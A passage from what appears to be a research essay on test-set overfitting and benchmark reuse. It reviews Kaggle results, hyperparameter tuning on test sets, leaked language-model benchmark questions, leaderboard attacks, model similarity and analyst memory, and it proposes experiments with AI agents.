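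The top tenth of entries should show the most overfitting. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, their public scores were about a point higher than their private scores. In a speech-recognition contest, their public scores were about a point lower, although contestants had made 24,263 submissions against only 3,171 public examples. In worst-case theory, there is almost no limit on overfitting with that many submissions and so few examples.

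A finer statistical test did find more large differences than chance should produce, especially among the top entries. But with test sets this large, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that some mild overfitting probably occurred but did not affect which entries were good. They suggest 10,000 test examples, public and private combined, as a reasonable minimum. Amazon's smallest tasks exactly meet that minimum, with 5,000 validation and 5,000 holdout examples.

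### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of choosing hyperparameters by test score, against the textbook rule. They trained 36,000 models on two image or signal datasets and three small language tasks. In each run they tried 30 random hyperparameter settings for one type of network, then picked the best setting once by validation score and once by test score. Choosing by test score raised reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on the smallest language task.

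Tuning all eight networks for a dataset on the test set left their ranking unchanged on three datasets and swapped one pair of neighbours on each of the other two. The top network on each dataset stayed the same. A comparison was unfair only if some networks had been tuned on the test set and others had not.

This is useful because the developers of well-known models such as BERT and RoBERTa chose settings on the same data they reported results on. But it doesn't test years of adaptive reuse, since random search is only weakly adaptive, as Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge. Picking one of 30 settings also takes less than 5 bits, so the theorem behind Amazon's explanation would lead us to expect little overfitting here.

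### Leaked questions in language-model benchmarks

Language models train on huge amounts of web text, which may include a benchmark's test questions and answers, a problem the older studies hardly had to consider. This can inflate a score even if nobody ever used the benchmark to make a decision. Adaptive reuse, by contrast, requires only scores, so it can happen with a test set that has never left the organiser's server.

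A fresh test set shows the combined effect of leaked questions and of choosing models by their test scores. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison between GSM8k, a much-used set of school mathematics problems, and GSM1k, a newly written equivalent. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Leaked questions are the usual explanation, but choosing among many training recipes by their GSM8k scores could also cause a drop.

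Publication dates help distinguish leaks from adaptive reuse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes evidence that models do worse on material published after their training data ends. Leaks readily explain a drop at that date, whereas adaptive reuse gives no particular reason for one. Fresh questions can't reveal what *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls "biased overtraining", which is heavy training on the type of task in the benchmark. A model trained this way may do equally well on new questions of the same type and still be weaker at everything else than its score suggests.

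Leaks may also damage rankings more than the 2019 results suggest. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) reports suspicious gains of very different sizes across many models, so two models with similar scores may not deserve equal trust. On the rebuilt image test sets, by contrast, models with similar scores had similar drops in score.

Short descriptions offer no protection against leaks, because a reproducer that trained on the same web text would pick up the same answers.

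Adaptive reuse of language-model benchmarks is harder to study. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that work on a popular benchmark gradually selects methods that suit it, much as repeated use of a validation set does, but does not measure the effect. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that the effect could be large in the worst case, because these benchmarks usually report many scores at once.

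Blum and Hardt's case for the Ladder assumes that few submissions set a new best score. When models receive several scores, one can be best for someone who cares mostly about coding and another for someone who cares mostly about translation. Many more submissions then count as improvements, and each improvement reveals something about the test set. Allouah and Duchi prove that the number of possible improvements can grow exponentially with the number of scores. With about log k scores, k submissions can cause as much overfitting as they could with unrestricted feedback.

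They tried this on archived results from four benchmarks. Their attack creates thousands of random rules for choosing which of two language models answers each question, keeps the rules that scored well, and combines their choices by vote. On HELM Lite, a benchmark of ten tasks, the attacker took first place without deserving it in 99.2% of trials if the leaderboard showed task scores for every submission that no earlier one had clearly beaten. If it showed only new records in the overall score, the rate was 0.8%. The averages over all four benchmarks were 95.2% and 48.5%, so even the stricter leaderboard often failed against tens of thousands of submissions.

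No ordinary developer works like this, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in normal development. Still, each of Amazon's tasks had a single score, so the one-bit experiment provides little evidence about teams that watch dozens of benchmarks while they build a language model.

### When models make the same mistakes

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, attribute the small gaps to the similarity of competing models. Among 66 ImageNet classifiers, two models were both right or both wrong about an image 85% of the time on average, compared with the 62% expected if they had made their mistakes independently.

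In the earlier example of 50 equally good models, independent mistakes made the winner's score about 0.8 points too high. If their mistakes were instead as strongly correlated as those of the ImageNet models (about 0.6), a lucky or unlucky set of images would raise or lower all their scores together. Only the part of each score that the models don't share could then produce a lucky winner, so the inflation would fall to about 0.5 points, which is what we would expect from about eight independent models.

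Mania and colleagues turned this into a guarantee. By the usual method, the 50,000 ImageNet evaluation images are enough to test about 257,000 models, each 75.6% accurate and fixed in advance, with every score correct to within one percentage point. Taking the models' similarity into account quadruples that number, but for a fixed number of models it narrows the margin of error by only about 4%.

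Mania and colleagues get a much larger number, about 100 million, by assuming that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent. They think this estimate is conservative because real models also share mistakes on the hard images.

They also found high similarity within automated searches. Twenty random candidates from one search for CIFAR-10 networks agreed on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% expected if networks of the same accuracy made independent mistakes. That search used earlier results to choose later candidates, so it resembles an agent's work more closely than the collection of published ImageNet models does.

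### When there are many possible answers

The number of classes may also matter. Flipping a bad rule's answers, as in the 500-rule vote, works only in a yes/no task. With 1,000 classes, knowing that an answer is wrong still leaves 999 possibilities. Feldman, Hardt and Roy Frostig proved that if an attacker starts with no knowledge of the labels, the number of scores needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes.

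Real attackers know more than that, since a good ImageNet classifier often has the right answer among its top two guesses. Choosing between those two is close to a yes/no task. The best attack in the paper used this trick to gain about 3 points on ImageNet with 5,000 submissions, while the formula for the random vote gives about 10 points on a yes/no task with the same numbers.

This can only be part of the explanation. The Kaggle study included 40 competitions scored by a measure normally used for yes/no tasks, and most of them showed no clear overfitting either. On Amazon's census and film-review tasks, which have two classes each, the agents' validation and holdout scores stayed close.

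### Researchers who forget, or stop changing their minds

The worst-case calculations assume an analyst who remembers every score exactly and uses all of them. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) studies more ordinary analysts, describing their knowledge as a state that changes with each new result and determines the next experiment.

One kind of analyst pays most attention to recent results. In each round, the influence of every older result is multiplied by a factor λ. If λ is 0.5, a result has less than a thousandth of its original influence after ten rounds. People and computers work with limited precision, so old results soon have no effect, and the analyst behaves like someone who remembers only the last few. The error then grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds instead of the square root.

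How much this helps depends on λ. The squared error is proportional to log(1/(1−λ))/log(1/λ), which is 1 for λ = 0.5, about 22 for λ = 0.9 and about 458 for λ = 0.99, so an analyst with a long memory gets little protection until the number of experiments is very large.

The other kind of analyst relies mainly on early results and responds less and less to new ones. This also limits overfitting, as long as a little noise is added to the scores.

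Amazon's explorer doesn't closely resemble a forgetful analyst, because it can reread its log and keep building on early edits. It looks somewhat more like an analyst who settles early, since searches of up to several hundred rounds produced only four to eight new best results per task. But a failed experiment can still influence what the agent tries next, so the count alone can't show whether it settled early. Bertran and colleagues call their experiments "an agent-level analogue" of this work, but they don't measure forgetting or early settling.

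### Which explanations the Amazon experiments can separate

A successful 32-token prompt shows that a short description was enough to get a similar score, but not whether the explorer's candidates made similar mistakes, because two models can have equal accuracy and fail on different images. The one-bit feedback result is consistent with even more of the explanations. Blum and Hardt's account would predict it, and an agent that forgets old results or settles early may not need exact scores either. The stress test doesn't help to choose between the explanations, since the reproducer had lost access to the data the explorer had trained on.

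Bertran and colleagues call model similarity "distinct from, but compatible with" their own view, and Mania and colleagues expect the full explanation to combine several causes. The causes may also be connected, because if researchers all choose from a short list of standard recipes and train on the same data, their models will probably make similar mistakes. Recht and colleagues made a related suggestion in 2019, that standard training methods might produce too few distinct models for serious overfitting to occur.

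The easiest measurement would be to check how often successive models submitted by an explorer during one run agree on the holdout examples. This needs no new searches if the models were saved. Researchers could use the agreement rate to estimate how much inflation to expect from luck alone, as in the example of the 50 models, and compare that estimate with the observed gap.

High agreement would not show that similarity was the reason for the small gap, though, because the strategies were also short. For that, the two have to come apart:

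- An agent could choose among very different types of model, each with its default settings. The candidates would make different mistakes, but naming the winner would take only a few bits.
- An agent could adjust hundreds of weights in an average of the same few models. The candidates would make nearly the same mistakes, but the final weights would take a long time to describe.

The second search should overfit more if description length matters more than similarity, and the first should overfit more if similarity matters more. The validation set would have to be small, perhaps a few hundred examples, because with 5,000 or more both gaps might be too small to measure.

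CIFAR-10 has six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, so experimenters could easily isolate the effect of the number of classes by running the same agent on the same images with ten labels or with two. They could test the effect of memory by letting one group of agents read the whole log and another only the last five results. If forgetting protects against overfitting, the agents with the full log should have larger gaps.

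### From agents to people

Even if all these tests favoured short descriptions, applying the result to human research would still be an inference, because no human took part in the Amazon experiments and nobody can reset a researcher's memory.

We can expect some resemblance between the agents and human researchers, because Claude learned machine learning largely from what people have written and uses the same networks and optimizers. But this also makes the agents less independent as evidence, since they started with methods that human researchers had already found, tested and named. The people who found those methods had no short names for them. Arora and Zhang's estimate for ResNet-152 is more relevant to their situation because it assumes a reader from before the network was invented, and it also gives a fairly short description.

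Human researchers also get more feedback than the explorer did. They can look at the individual images a model gets wrong, and on many public benchmarks they can read the correct labels. Many research groups see each other's results and publish mostly their successes, while each Amazon explorer worked alone for at most several hundred rounds. An explanation for one such search may not cover millions of tests by thousands of people.

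Researchers could test part of the question without resetting anyone, because the reproducer can be an agent even when the explorer was a person. Kaggle has released the public and private scores of past submissions, and many winners have described their methods. Researchers could condense those descriptions to 32 tokens, give them to fresh agents, and check whether the entries that are hardest to rebuild also had the largest drops from public to private score. They would need competitions that ended after the agent's training cutoff, since otherwise the agent might already know the winning solution.
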